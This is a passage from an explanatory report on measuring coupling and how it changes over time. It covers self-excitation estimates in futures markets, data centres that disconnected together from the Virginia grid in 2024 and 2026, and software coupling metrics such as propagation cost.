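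The paper also covers the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, when a large order set off a burst of automated selling and prices plunged within minutes. The ratio *n*, which had averaged 0.72, reached 0.95 at the peak. It had not moved unusually on 27 April, when prices fell by a similar amount after a ratings agency downgraded Greek debt. On the day of the crash, *n* was already above its 95 per cent quantile at 14:30, 15 minutes before the peak. This is weak evidence that *n* can warn of a crash, because by definition it exceeds that level in one window out of 20, or about twice in an ordinary trading day.

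### A longer memory and a constant ratio

Hardiman, Bercot and Bouchaud (2013), in *Critical reflexivity in financial markets*, reached a different result for the same contract. They replaced the exponential with a power law, in which the response decays in proportion to 1/*s*^1.15 after a shortest reaction time, τ₀. If τ₀ is one second, half of the response to a price change arrives within about 100 seconds, but a quarter is still to come after nearly three hours. A 30-minute window misses much of the response, so they joined two months of trading hours into one continuous record and adjusted the record for the average daily pattern.

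Hardiman and colleagues' estimate of *n* stayed close to 1 from 1998 to 2011. But the shortest reaction time fell steadily, at roughly the pace of Moore's law, the observation that computers double in speed about every 18 months. The researchers conclude that traders and their programs had become faster but no more responsive overall.

To test whether this could explain the earlier finding, they simulated price changes with *n* fixed at 1 and only the reaction time falling, then analysed them with an exponential response and 30-minute windows. The resulting ratio was below 1 and rose steadily from 1998, much like the published one. The 2012 method can therefore produce a rise when *n* has not changed, but this does not show that *n* was constant in the real market, because the simulation assumed it.

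### Estimating *n* from counts

In *Branching ratio approximation for the self-exciting Hawkes process*, Hardiman and Bouchaud (2014) estimate *n* without choosing the shape of the response, using only the mean and variance of the number of events in windows of equal length. They derive the formula from the correlations between event rates at different times, but a shorter argument gives the same result.

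Each background event starts a family, which consists of the event itself, the events it triggers, the events those trigger, and so on. Let *S* be the size of a family.

1. As with line outages, the mean size is E[*S*] = 1/(1 − *n*).
2. The number of children follows a Poisson distribution with mean *n*, and each child starts a family of its own. The variance of a sum of a Poisson number of independent terms is the mean number of terms times the mean square of each, so Var[*S*] = *n*E[*S*²].
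3. The mean square is the variance plus the square of the mean, so E[*S*²] = *n*E[*S*²] + 1/(1 − *n*)². This gives E[*S*²] = 1/(1 − *n*)³.
4. A window of length *W* contains *μW* families on average, provided that it is long enough for nearly all families to fit inside. The count then has a mean of *μW*/(1 − *n*) and, by the rule in step 2, a variance of *μW*/(1 − *n*)³.

Dividing the mean by the variance leaves (1 − *n*)², and so

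*n* = 1 − √(mean/variance).

If the windows contain 20 price changes on average with a variance of 80, the mean is one quarter of the variance. The square root of one quarter is 0.5, so *n* is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. If the variance equals the mean, as it does for independent events, *n* is 0. A rise in *n* from 0.3 to 0.75 means the ratio of variance to mean has risen from about 2 to 16.

The dispute depends on the condition in step 4. A window that is too short splits families, which reduces the variance and makes *n* look too small.

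### Fixed and shrinking windows

Hardiman and Bouchaud first applied the formula with a fixed window of 30 seconds. The ratio rose from about 0.25 in 1998 to 0.65 in 2010, close to the result of the more complicated method. They then repeated the calculation with a window that halved every 18 months, and the rise disappeared. The ratio now depended on the length of the first window, approaching 1 for long ones, but it stayed roughly constant over the years for each starting length.

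A calculation with the power-law response shows why. The share of the response that arrives within a window of length *W* is 1 − (τ₀/*W*)^0.15, where τ₀ is the reaction time, so the share depends only on the ratio of τ₀ to *W*. The table assumes that τ₀ was one second in 1998 and halved every 18 months, and that the total response stayed at 1.

| Year | Shortest reaction time | Response within 30 seconds | Shrinking window | Response within shrinking window |
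|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1998 | 1 second | 0.40 | 30 seconds | 0.40 |
| 2001 | 0.25 seconds | 0.51 | 7.5 seconds | 0.40 |
| 2004 | 0.06 seconds | 0.60 | 1.9 seconds | 0.40 |
| 2007 | 0.016 seconds | 0.68 | 0.5 seconds | 0.40 |
| 2010 | 0.004 seconds | 0.74 | 0.12 seconds | 0.40 |

The count formula does not calculate exactly this share, but in simulations, as the window grows, its shortfall below the true *n* shrinks in nearly the same way. The values in the middle column move most of the way from the old ratio to the new one, even though the total response does not change.

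In the shrinking-window test, an analyst can flatten almost any smooth rise by choosing how fast the window shrinks, so the pace needs an independent justification. Hardiman and Bouchaud state that halving the window every 18 months keeps the average number of events per window roughly constant. But if the 2012 figures are right, that number falls sharply. Ten minutes of trading contained about 150 price changes in 1998 and 350 in 2010, so a window that held 7.5 price changes in 1998 would have held about 0.07 in 2010.

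A better justification is the fall in reaction times that Hardiman and colleagues estimated in 2013. But part of that fall may come from more precise timestamps. Filimonov and Sornette (2013) report in *Apparent criticality and calibration issues in the Hawkes self-excited point process model* that recorded times were uncertain by 0.5 to 1 second before 2009, and by only tens of milliseconds from the second half of 2009.

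### Self-excitation that is not there

That paper replied to the claim that *n* had always been close to 1. Its most damaging argument is that changes in the background rate can inflate estimates of *n*, as an example with the count formula shows. Suppose that price changes never trigger one another, but half of the windows fall in quiet periods with 10 price changes on average and half in busy periods with 30. The overall mean is 20 and the variance is 120, of which 20 comes from chance and 100 from the difference between the periods. The formula then gives an *n* of 0.59, although the true value is 0.

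Filimonov and Sornette did the same on a larger scale. They took the actual number of price changes on each day from 1998 to 2012, placed each change at an independent random time within its day, and analysed two months at a time with a power-law response, as Hardiman and colleagues had done. The estimates hovered around 1 for almost the whole period and stayed above 0.8 even when unusually short trading days were excluded. Standard checks of the fit did not reveal the error.

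On 18 September 2007, the US Federal Reserve announced an interest rate of 4.75 per cent when investors had expected 5 per cent, and trading activity jumped immediately. A model that assumes the same pattern of trading every day attributes much of that jump to self-excitation, although outside news caused it.

The reply also objects to the length of the assumed memory. With the power law that Hardiman and colleagues fitted and a reaction time of one second, 5 per cent of the response to a price change would arrive more than 480 trading days later. It is hard to believe that a single small price change has an effect for that long, although Hardiman and colleagues reported a faster decay beyond about 1,000 seconds.

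Another objection is less convincing. For March and April 2001, Filimonov and Sornette found two sets of parameters that each fitted better than any similar set. The first had an *n* of 1.1, close to the value in the 2013 paper. The second fitted better overall and had an *n* of only 0.08. Hardiman and Bouchaud reply that the second set reflects how the data were recorded, because the exchange sent out price changes in bundles and the changes in each bundle received nearly identical timestamps. They are probably right, since the second set has a reaction time of 0.3 milliseconds, far too short to detect in records that were uncertain by half a second or more.

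When Filimonov and Sornette chose the best fit in every period, *n* was low until 2002, rose until 2006 and then varied between about 0.8 and 1.1. They consider their 2012 result upheld. The low early values are doubtful for the reason just given, and the later ones are not far from their opponents' estimates.

### Where the dispute stands

Later work has mostly favoured a ratio below 1. Lallouache and Challet (2014), in *The limits of statistical significance of Hawkes processes fitted to financial data*, examined euro-dollar trades from early 2012. They chose a currency market because it runs around the clock, which avoids having to join separate trading days. They estimated *n* at about 0.8, but the estimate depended on the assumed response. For the same hours of trading, one exponential gave 0.41, two gave 0.64, and various power laws gave between 0.67 and 0.77. The single exponential,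 the form used in the 2012 study, clearly fitted worst. No version gave a statistically acceptable fit to two consecutive days.

To avoid mistaking a changing background for self-excitation, a model can let the background rate vary over time. *Hawkes process model with a time-dependent background rate* (2017) develops a flexible method for this. Sornette, Wehrli and Wheatley (2020), in *Scale-, Time- and Asset-Dependence of Hawkes Process Estimates*, applied the same idea to the E-mini and to trading between euros and dollars. They found that with a varying background, *n* depends little on the length of the window and is usually far from 1. The published version (2021) reports that assuming a constant background makes little difference in windows of up to two hours but can raise the estimate of *n* by as much as 0.3 in windows of several days.

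This counts against the claim that *n* was always 1, since that claim rested on two-month records. However, Sornette is a party to the dispute. A flexible background can also make the estimate of *n* too low. If it follows every burst of trading, it counts triggered events as background and pushes *n* towards 0. The 2021 article uses a statistical criterion to limit this flexibility, so its result depends partly on how well the criterion separates background events from triggered ones.

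Even if the ratio were below 1, *n* might not have risen between 1998 and 2010. If *n* stayed at 0.8 while responses became faster, the response measured within a fixed window would still rise, provided that much of the response in the early years came after the window ended. Both sides accept that the response within half an hour became stronger, but it is still unclear whether the total response did. That depends on how much of the slow part is real and how much comes from changes in the background.

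Hardiman and Bouchaud consider it very plausible that markets do not follow a Hawkes process exactly. In that case, an *n* of 1 is only the closest description a Hawkes model can give.

### Faster controllers

The same mistake is possible with any automated controller that becomes faster. Suppose that each adjustment by a grid controller leads to an average of 0.5 further adjustments by other equipment, after exponentially distributed delays that average 60 seconds. A new version of the controller changes only the average delay, shortening it to 10 seconds. An analyst who counts only the adjustments in the first 60 seconds would get 0.32 for the old version and 0.50 for the new one, and might report that the response had become more than 50% stronger. A count over ten minutes would give 0.50 for both versions.

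Over long windows, changes in demand and weather can look like self-excitation, so it is safer to calculate the response for several window lengths, before and after the update. If only the values for short windows rise, the controller has become faster. If the values for long windows rise too, and the background has not become more variable, the response has become stronger. This comparison is difficult with a power-law response, because the values keep rising as the window gets longer.

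A fixed window can still be useful, because coupling includes speed. An operator who needs 30 seconds to intervene has good reason to ask how much will happen in that time. By that standard, coupling in the E-mini market tightened, unless better clocks account for the rise in the 30-second figure. It is a mistake, though, to treat that figure as the total response.

A sudden change would also show up quickly in the market data, because ten minutes of trading in 2010 produced as many price changes as the Bonneville grid has line outages in five months. But a change in *n* cannot be traced to one retrained program, because the price changes come from many firms' programs, which the data do not identify. The 2012 model also counts every price change equally, whatever its size.

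The ratio describes only how one market excites itself. To measure coupling between markets, or between a controller and a grid, an analyst needs a separate response curve for each pair of event types. Bacry, Mastromatteo and Muzy (2015) describe this version in *Hawkes processes in finance*. It resembles the table of branching ratios for line outages and load shedding, but includes the delay as well as the strength of each response. In the standard form, no response can be negative, so the model cannot represent a controller that calms the system after a disturbance. Bacry and colleagues also describe non-linear versions that allow negative responses, but most of the exact formulas no longer apply to them.

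## Data centres that disconnect together from the US grid

After a power disturbance, investigators can ask equipment owners what their equipment did. On 10 July 2024, about 1,500 megawatts (MW) of load disconnected from the grid in the zone of Dominion Energy, Virginia's largest utility. NERC, which writes reliability standards for North American power grids, found in its *Incident Review* that all of the lost load came from data centres. Their own protection systems, rather than utility equipment, had disconnected them and moved them to backup power.

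The disturbance began at about 7 pm, when a lightning arrester failed on a 230-kilovolt transmission line and caused a permanent fault, or short circuit. The line's protection correctly disconnected it, then tried three times at each end to switch it back on, which works when a fault is temporary. The two ends made their first attempt together and the later ones separately, so the attempts caused five more faults, for a total of six in 82 seconds. Each fault lasted between 42 and 66 milliseconds and lowered the voltage nearby to between 25 and 40 per cent of normal.

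About 1,260 MW left at the third dip in voltage, 16 seconds after the first, and did not return for hours.

### Ride-through and the three-dip rule

Ride-through is the ability of equipment to stay connected to the grid through a brief disturbance. Data-centre owners care more about keeping their computers running, so they install uninterruptible power supplies (UPS) that take over as soon as the voltage dips.

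How the load returns to the grid depends on the UPS design. A static UPS switches the load to batteries and returns it to the grid once the voltage recovers, usually within milliseconds. One unit may serve 2 to 5 MW of equipment or a single rack of 3 to 4 kW. A rotary UPS uses a flywheel to supply power while a diesel engine starts, and staff typically have to transfer the load back to the grid by hand.

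Some data centres also count dips. In a typical scheme, three dips within a minute send the whole site to backup power, where it stays until someone reconnects it manually. Slides from NERC (2025) call this "3 strikes you're out". NERC attributes most of the 2024 loss to this rule combined with the repeated attempts to switch the line back on.

The rule is reasonable for a single building, since repeated dips may mean the supply is about to fail. But one faulty line can trigger it in seconds. Shalin Savalia, who designs data-centre power systems at Amazon Web Services but writes in his own name, describes the event in POWER Magazine's *3 GW Off PJM, Again* as a clash between two protection schemes that nobody had coordinated. NERC's timings suggest a small adjustment would have prevented it. If both ends of the line had waited 45 seconds longer before their second attempt to reconnect, and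 delayed their third attempts to match, no minute would have contained three dips.

### The larger loss of July 2026

At 07:56 on 22 July 2026, a fault on another 230-kilovolt line in Dominion's zone caused about 3,800 MW of load to switch to backup power. Wharton (2026), in *July 22, 2026 Dominion Load Transfer Event*, calls this the largest load transfer that PJM has experienced. PJM operates the grid in all or part of 13 states, including Virginia. According to Dominion's preliminary findings in the same presentation, the fault occurred when a conductor pulled out of its sleeve, apparently because badly tightened bolts had made the joint overheat.

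The line's protection again worked as designed and repeatedly tried to switch the line back on. The first fault came at 07:56:09 and a second followed immediately. The third came at 07:56:25, 16 seconds after the first, as in 2024. Dominion logged a loss of 2,970 MW at 07:56:33. The timing fits the three-dip rule, but Wharton attributes the loss only to "voltage ride-through performance", and the customers returned their load within 30 minutes instead of hours.

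PJM attributes a second wave of disconnections, totalling 1,099 MW, to a different cause. When the first data centres disconnected, less power flowed through the lines and the voltage rose, which led other data centres to disconnect. If this is correct, the data centres affected one another through the grid, and the event was a short cascade as well as a shared reaction to one fault.

The published times leave the cause of the second loss uncertain. Dominion logged it at 07:57:40, only ten seconds after the last attempt to switch the line on, so the final dips may have caused it directly. The faulted line would then be a common cause of both waves. The records are also inconsistent. PJM's total load had already fallen by 3,779 MW at 07:56:45, almost a minute before the second loss in Dominion's log, and the two waves add up to 4,069 MW, more than either company's estimate of the total. Fast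 recorders at the individual sites could show when each one disconnected.

### More load or a larger share of it

The amount lost grew by a factor of 2.5 between the two events. This could happen because more data centres were running, because a larger share of them responded, or both. To separate these changes, let *s*(*v*) be the share of load lost when the voltage falls to a level *v*:

*s*(*v*) = power lost at sites where the voltage fell to *v* / power those sites were drawing just before.

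The total loss is the exposed load multiplied by the share of it that disconnects. If sites drawing 1,000 MW lose 400 MW, the share is 40 per cent. Doubling the number of identical sites would double the loss but leave the share unchanged. A change of settings at the existing sites could also double the loss, by raising the share to 80 per cent. The grid operator has to cope with the total loss in both cases, but only the change of settings affects how strongly each data centre responds.

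The length, number and spacing of the dips also affect the share, so comparisons should be between similar faults. The 2024 and 2026 events are unusually similar in these ways, but the data for calculating the share are incomplete.

| | 10 July 2024 | 22 July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Load lost | About 1,500 MW | About 3,800 MW |
| Data-centre load in the affected area | No figure in NERC's review | At most about 6,434 MW in two areas |
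| Voltage during the faults | 25–40% of normal | Shown only in a chart |
| Time to clear each fault | 42–66 milliseconds | 33–50 milliseconds |
| Time from first to third fault | 16 seconds | 16 seconds |
| Highest grid frequency (normally 60 Hz) | 60.047 Hz | 60.092 Hz |

The 6,434 MW figure is the sum of the highest loads that Dominion gives for data centres in Loudoun County (4,248 MW) and Prince William County (2,186 MW). The two peaks may not have coincided, so the actual load that morning was probably lower. If all of the lost load was in these two counties, the share lost was at least 59 per cent.

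For the 2024 event to have removed the same share of the exposed load, that load would have had to be about 2,540 MW, but Dominion's demand figures suggest that it was higher. The summer peak for the whole zone, including homes and other businesses, rose by 2,065 MW between 2024 and 2026. Even if data centres in the two counties accounted for all of that growth, their maximum load in 2024 would have been about 4,370 MW, and the event would have removed 34 per cent of it. For the share to have stayed constant, everyone else's demand at the peak would have had to fall by about 1,800 MW, which seems unlikely because the temperature reached 100°F on the day of the 2026 peak.

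A larger share of the area's data-centre load probably disconnected in 2026, but the equipment had not necessarily become more sensitive. The second fault may have been closer to more data centres, exposing more of them to a deep voltage dip. High voltage may also have tripped sites that had stayed connected through the dips. An analyst could rule out these explanations only by comparing sites that experienced the same voltage.

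### Events in Texas

The Texas grid operator, ERCOT, has come closer to that comparison. ERCOT (2025) lists 24 events in areas with many large electronic loads, all of which were cryptocurrency mines. In four of these events, the fault cut the line that supplied the mines, so their ride-through settings made no difference. ERCOT used recorders where the sites connect to the grid to confirm that the voltage had dropped and to measure how much load had disconnected.

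The Miami Herald reports that ERCOT has raised its count to at least 26 events since 2023 in which data centres or cryptocurrency mines abruptly disconnected. This total and the earlier one cover different periods and kinds of site, so subtracting one from the other does not give the number of new events. A count is also a poor measure of coupling, because it can rise simply when there are more sites to disconnect.

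ERCOT's *Results of Final Ad Hoc Interim VRT Assessment for Large Loads* (2026) identifies four groups of sites with inadequate voltage ride-through. If the sites in any one group drew all the power that ERCOT has approved for them, the group could cause a loss of more than 3,200 MW, which is ERCOT's safe limit for the grid's frequency. In June 2026 every group was drawing less than that in total. The danger will therefore increase as these sites grow into their approved capacity, even if their ride-through settings stay the same.

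The same distinction matters when calculating the share lost. The four mines in ERCOT's Central Texas group, for example, had approval for 890 MW. If they were drawing only half of that when a fault occurred, dividing the loss by the approved figure would give half the true share.

### Models that cannot predict the response

Grid planners normally use simulations to estimate how much load a fault might remove. In September 2025 NERC asked grid companies how they modelled large loads. According to SAN's *Officials issue their highest alert yet on data centers’ electricity demand*, the resulting report found that the models could not predict how 77 per cent of operating data-centre load (25,504 of 33,282 MW) would behave during a disturbance.

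NERC responded on 4 May 2026 with a Level 3 alert, its highest level. The alert, *Computational Load Modeling, Studies, Instrumentation, Commissioning, Operations, Protection, and Control* (2026), sets out seven actions for grid companies, including collecting each site's UPS settings, the voltages at which its protection would disconnect it, and the voltage and time delay for reconnecting. Transmission owners should also install recorders that capture each site's behaviour during faults, or get access to existing ones. Grid companies had to report their progress by 3 August, but NERC cannot penalise them for ignoring the actions themselves.

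The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which can make such rules binding, ordered NERC in July 2026 to file a first set of standards by the end of the year. *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements* (Patel, 2026) reports that NERC and PJM submitted separate proposals to FERC in November.

The plans Wharton outlined in August mainly concerned disclosure. Transmission owners and distribution companies would have to set requirements for connecting data centres, and planners would have to specify the data they need for their models, including data on tripping, ride-through and recovery. The first phase would not specify how deep or long a dip a data centre must withstand, but NERC expected to add a minimum in 2027.

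The drafts also raised the threshold at which sites would have to register with NERC, from 20 MW with a connection of at least 60 kilovolts in May to 50 MW with at least 100 kilovolts by August. Sites between these limits could still disconnect in a fault, but any calculation based only on registered sites would leave them out.

The Data Center Coalition, the industry's trade group, responded cautiously to the May alert. Its vice president of energy, Aaron Tinjum, told SAN that NERC's guidance should reflect the "technical capabilities and limitations" of the equipment and should not single out one industry. Savalia agrees that there are limits, writing that some firmware does not allow the necessary adjustments, some changes would require years of redesign, and some existing equipment cannot ride through a deep dip at all.

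These limits are a good argument against imposing a strict minimum immediately, but they do not justify keeping the settings private. An owner whose equipment cannot ride through a fault can still tell the planners so, as Savalia recommends. He also wants utilities to publish how and when they switch faulted lines back on. This is fair, because in 2024 the data centres' rule caused trouble only in combination with the timing of the utility's switching.

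Texas regulators have already approved a standard that requires large loads to stay connected through grid disturbances (ERCOT, 2026), and Savalia writes that it took effect on 1 August. If existing sites change their settings in response, ERCOT's recorders could show whether the share of load lost at a given voltage falls.

### A settings change overnight

Planners who do not know a site's settings have to assume some. Savalia reports that ERCOT advises them to assume that such a site disconnects when the voltage is below 75 per cent of normal for 20 milliseconds, and remains disconnected for the rest of the simulation. The NERC alert mentions, only as an illustration, a relay that disconnects a site after 30 seconds below 85 per cent. The table shows the results of applying these settings and three versions of the counting rule to the dips that NERC recorded on 10 July 2024.

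| Setting that sends a site to backup power | Result on 10 July 2024 |
|---|---|
| Below 75% of normal voltage for 20 milliseconds | Leaves at the first dip |
| Three dips in a minute | Leaves at the third dip, after 16 seconds |
| Four dips in a minute | Leaves at the fourth dip, after 21 seconds |
| Five dips in a minute | No lasting transfer |
| Below 85% of normal voltage for 30 seconds | No lasting transfer |

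Every affected site would disconnect at once under the first of the two assumed voltage settings, and none would under the second. Neither forecast matches the event, in which most of the sustained loss came at the third dip.

The table also shows how coupling can change without any construction. Suppose an owner's engineers raise the limit from three dips to five. The site still has the same cables, batteries and computers, and its dependency on grid electricity is still physical, but a fault like the one in 2024 would no longer send it to backup power for hours. Lowering the limit would make the site more likely to disconnect, and planners who had not received the new setting would continue to model the old one.

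Such changes may also affect many sites at once. Savalia attributes "correlated tripping" to companies copying reference designs from one campus to the next. An owner who uses the same firmware everywhere could change a whole region's response with one update, which would be a common cause of any resulting disconnections.

NERC's alert asks planning authorities to count changes in settings, parameters and configuration as a "qualified change", which triggers a new review of the grid's protection and stability. Growth in load and the conversion of a cryptocurrency mine into a site for training AI models would also qualify. The alert also asks transmission owners to test a new site at full load and at no load before it enters service, and to repeat parts of the testing after significant changes.

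If possible, the tests should also raise and lower the voltage by 10 per cent while the computers are running. The reduction would miss the behaviour that mattered in 2024, because a site with either of the voltage settings in the table would stay connected at 90 per cent of normal voltage, and a single dip would not trigger a rule that requires three. The increase could be more useful, as it would reveal sites that disconnect when the voltage is high, which may be what happened in the second wave of 2026.

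Savalia suggests testing against the patterns of real disturbances. A technician could, for example, feed the six dips of July 2024 into a spare UPS and its controls on a test bench, and note whether they transfer the load and at which dip. If the owner repeated this test after every update and stored the result with the date and firmware version, planners would have a record of how each site responds over time. They could combine these results with the sites' current loads to calculate the share of load that a similar fault would disconnect. A grid operator could use the same approach after retraining an AI controller.

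A bench test can miss interactions with cooling equipment or other parts of the site, so recordings of real faults are still needed. Gigawatt-sized losses are too rare to show the effects of frequent updates. PJM has reported three since July 2024, including one of about 1,500 MW in February 2025. Smaller faults are much more common, and each one tests every site that experiences the voltage dip. The recordings must include faults that a site rode through, because the share of faults causing disconnection would always be 100 per cent in a log of disconnections alone. If a site has stayed connected through several dips to 40 per cent of normal voltage and then disconnects during a similar one, its owner can check which settings changed in between.

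## The Mozilla redesign and software coupling metrics

Software engineers can measure coupling without waiting for a failure, because they have a complete copy of every version of a program. A tool can list which parts of the code use which others, and an analyst can run it again on each new version. MacCormack, Rusnak and Baldwin (2005), in *Exploring the Structure of Complex Software Designs*, did this for the Mozilla web browser. Its developers redesigned it in 1998 to make it more modular, so that a programmer could change one part without disturbing the rest. The researchers compared Mozilla, whose code began as a commercial product, with the open-source Linux operating system.

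Propagation cost measures coupling as the share of all pairs of source files in which a change to one can affect the other, directly or through other files. The first public version of Mozilla had a propagation cost of about 17 per cent, compared with about 5 per cent for a version of Linux of similar size. The redesign reduced Mozilla's figure to below 3 per cent, making it less tightly coupled than Linux.

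A "change" in this measure is a programmer's edit rather than a disturbance in a running system. A high propagation cost means that one edit may break distant parts of the program or require edits to them. The measure does not include time delays, so it covers the strength of coupling but not its speed.

### From a matrix to a percentage

The calculation starts with a design structure matrix, a square table with one row and one column for each source file. *Exploring the Duality between Product and Organizational Architectures* (MacCormack, Baldwin and Rusnak, 2012) fills in the matrix by searching the code for function calls, which are instructions to run another piece of code. If file A calls a function in file B, A depends on B, so an edit to B may affect A.

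Suppose a program has four files, A, B, C and D, and A calls B, B calls C, and C calls D. The table shows how the file in each row depends on the files in the columns.

| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | itself | directly | indirectly | indirectly |
| B | – | itself | directly | indirectly |
| C | – | – | itself | directly |
| D | – | – | – | itself |

For a program with thousands of files, a computer finds the indirect dependencies by repeatedly multiplying the matrix of direct ones by itself. The square of the matrix shows which files are two calls apart, and the cube shows which are three apart. The example has three direct dependencies, two pairs of files that are two calls apart, and one pair that is three apart. Counting each file's dependency on itself adds four, for a total of 10 of the 16 possible pairs, or 62.5 per cent.

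| Arrangement | Direct dependencies | Pairs in which a change can spread | Propagation cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain from A to D | 3 | 10 of 16 | 62.5% |
| Chain closed into a loop (D also calls A) | 4 | 16 of 16 | 100% |
| Chain cut in the middle (B no longer calls C) | 2 | 6 of 16 | 37.5% |
| A, B and C each call D directly | 3 | 7 of 16 | 44% |

One extra call creates a loop, which raises the propagation cost to its maximum because every file can then affect every other. The last row has as many direct dependencies as the chain but a much lower propagation cost, since no edit can travel more than one step. The 2012 study found this pattern in real software, where an open-source spreadsheet had slightly more dependencies per pair of files than its commercial counterpart but a propagation cost of 24 per cent, compared with 54 per cent for the commercial program.

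Growth complicates comparisons between versions. In every program that MacCormack and colleagues had analysed by 2012, propagation cost stayed level or fell as the program grew. They report a propagation cost of about 7.2 per cent for two versions of Linux, one with 1,032 source files and one with 6,675. An average edit could therefore reach 74 files in the smaller version and 479 in the larger one, leaving a programmer with many more files to check.

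Growth cannot plausibly explain Mozilla's improvement. Even if all the new files had been unconnected to the old ones, the browser would have had to grow to about two and a half times its size for its propagation cost to fall from 17 to 3 per cent.

Propagation cost is useful for tracking change mainly because it has no sampling error. It needs only one copy of the code from before the change and one from after, whereas detecting a modest change in the branching ratio of line outages takes years of records. However, it measures only how effects could spread, so a call that runs every second counts the same as one that has never run.

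### Static, dynamic and change coupling

Other metrics describe individual classes, the units into which programmers divide much modern software. A tool computes static metrics by reading the code without running it. Chidamber and Kemerer proposed the best-known static count in the 1990s: the number of other classes that a class uses or is used by. *The Case for Explicit Coupling Constraints* (Ziane and Ó Cinnéide, 2018) defines a static dependency as any place where one element of a program contains the name of another.

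The names in a program's source code do not always identify the code that will run. A grid-control program might call a generic "controller" interface, while a setting selects one of five controller classes at start-up. A static count would typically record one dependency, on the interface, and would not change if an operator switched classes. Static counts also include code that no longer runs.

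In the early 2000s, Arisholm and colleagues measured dynamic coupling by recording which objects send messages to which others while a program runs. These records show which class actually handled the messages and how often. In maintenance releases of a large Java system, they found that some dynamic measures helped identify the classes that programmers later changed, and provided information that static measures did not.

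However, a recording covers only what happened during the run. Code that handles an overloaded line may run for a few minutes a year, so recording a week of ordinary operation would probably show no coupling in that code. Sohn (2022), in *Using Evolutionary Coupling to Establish Relevance Links Between Tests and Code Units*, adds that developers often switch such recording off because it slows the program down, or have no time for it between frequent releases.

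Change coupling uses the record of past edits, without reading or running the code, on the assumption that parts programmers repeatedly edit together belong together. Sohn measures the distance between a piece of code and a test as the average number of saved changes, or commits, between an edit to one and the nearest edit to the other. Suppose programmers edited the code in commits 0 and 3, and the test in commits 1, 3 and 4. From the code's side, the distances are 1 and 0, which average 0.5. From the test's side, they are 1, 0 and 1, which average 0.67. The two values differ because a test may check several pieces of code, so Sohn's tool, CEMENT, multiplies them for the closest candidates and ranks the results.

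Counting how often files are edited together can reveal links that function calls don't show, such as two files that must use the same unit for voltage. But new code has no edit history, and a programmer who updates the copyright notice in every file creates meaningless links. The measure also responds slowly to decoupling. If engineers separate two files that they had edited together 40 times, those edits remain in the record, and only a shorter estimation window would remove them.

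### Four versions of Eclipse

A redesign can be used to test whether coupling metrics reflect the changes engineers make. Anquetil and Laval (2012), in *Legacy Software Restructuring*, used Eclipse for such a test. Developers restructured this programming environment for version 2.1 and again for version 3.0, when it became a general platform for desktop applications. They reasoned that a useful metric should improve when professionals restructure a system and the new structure lasts for years, as Eclipse's did.

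Their main metric calculates a module's coupling to each other module by dividing the number of dependencies between the two modules' classes by twice the number of possible class pairs, then adds up the results. The table gives the average for packages, which are Java's groupings of classes, and the largest set of packages that all depend on one another, directly or indirectly.

| Version | Classes | Packages | Average coupling of packages | Packages in the largest set of loops |
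|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0.1 | 3,209 | 101 | 0.058 | 16 |
| 2.1 | 4,034 | 144 | 0.068 | 21 |
| 3.0 | 6,449 | 251 | 0.065 | 48 |
| 3.1 | 7,612 | 307 | 0.065 | 66 |

Coupling rose in the first restructuring and fell slightly in the second. Results were worse on a simpler metric, the number of outside classes on which a package depends, which rose for 75 packages and fell for 25 in the step to version 3.0. The loops, sets of packages in which each can affect every other, grew throughout. The 66 packages in such a set in version 3.1 would by themselves give a propagation cost of 4.6 per cent at the package level, compared with 2.5 per cent for the 16 packages in version 2.0.1.

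Anquetil and Laval also found that their main metric can fall simply because a program grows. The number of dependencies rises roughly in line with the number of classes, while the number of possible pairs rises with its square. The effect is clearest in plug-ins, the larger units that Eclipse's developers distribute separately. Versions 3.0 and 3.1 both had 26 plug-ins, but the number of classes rose by 18 per cent, so the number of pairs rose by 39 per cent. The number of calls rose by only 15 per cent. Calls per pair therefore fell by about 18 per cent, even if nobody had loosened the coupling, and the average coupling of plug-ins fell from 0.004 to 0.003. The argument is less convincing for packages, whose average size shrank from 32 classes to 25 over the four versions.

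They conclude that the rule of keeping coupling low, at least as existing metrics measure it, is "largely over-rated". One restructured program is weak evidence for such a broad claim, and the new versions also added features, which bring new dependencies. Eclipse's developers may also have cared more about plug-ins than packages. There were no loops between plug-ins, because Eclipse forbids them. Ziane and Ó Cinnéide propose extending such bans to any dependency that a system's designers want to rule out, with a tool that reports each violation. The tool would reveal a single unwanted dependency immediately, whereas that dependency might barely change an average over 307 packages.

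A metric that hardly changes may be insensitive. In *Empirical Confirmation (and Refutation) of Presumptions on Software* (2018), Moshkovich applied 36 metrics to 95 versions of 19 Java programs. The typical new version kept 97 per cent of the old classes and 94 per cent of the links between them, yet only about one class in six had exactly the same neighbours as before. Metrics based on the whole network of classes were fairly stable from version to version. But much of that stability remained when Moshkovich altered the network at random, so a steady value does not show that the design stayed the same.

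### Faults, edits and size

Coupling metrics matter only if they predict problems. Anquetil and Laval cite studies in which the metrics were good predictors of which classes contain faults, and one in which a model that included them predicted maintenance effort. MacCormack and colleagues cite a 2006 study by Cataldo and colleagues, which found that modifications took longer if they involved files that tend to change along with others.

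Sohn studied a related task, finding the faulty code after a test has failed. Across 15 open-source projects, one method ranked code by its change coupling to the failed test, and an established one compared the code with the text of bug reports. Together they located 39 faults, of which 16 were found only by change coupling, 21 only by the text method, and 2 by both. Edit histories therefore contain information that the text does not. But the test had already failed in each case, so the result does not show that high coupling predicts faults.

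Class size is a serious problem for such predictions. Suppose a program averages one fault per 500 lines, regardless of coupling. A class of 2,000 lines that uses 20 other classes would have four faults on average, and a class of 200 lines that uses two others would have 0.4. Ten times the coupling would go with ten times the faults, even though coupling had no effect. In a 2001 study of a large telecommunications program, El Emam and colleagues found that the coupling metrics and others like them were associated with faults, but that none of these associations remained after they controlled for class size.

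Controlling for size may overcorrect, since some classes are long because they have to coordinate many others. Even so, anyone who claims that increased coupling has made a program more fragile should first check whether the program has simply grown.

### Websites and their suppliers

Much of what a program needs lies outside its own code. To open a website, a browser first asks the domain name system (DNS) for the site's numerical address. Many sites also use a content delivery network (CDN), which keeps copies of their pages close to users, and a certificate authority, which vouches for their identity. Kashaf, Sekar and Agarwal (2020) found in *Analyzing Third Party Service Dependencies in Modern Web Services* that 89 per cent of the 100,000 most popular websites critically depend on an outside provider of one of these services, meaning that they lose the service if that provider fails.

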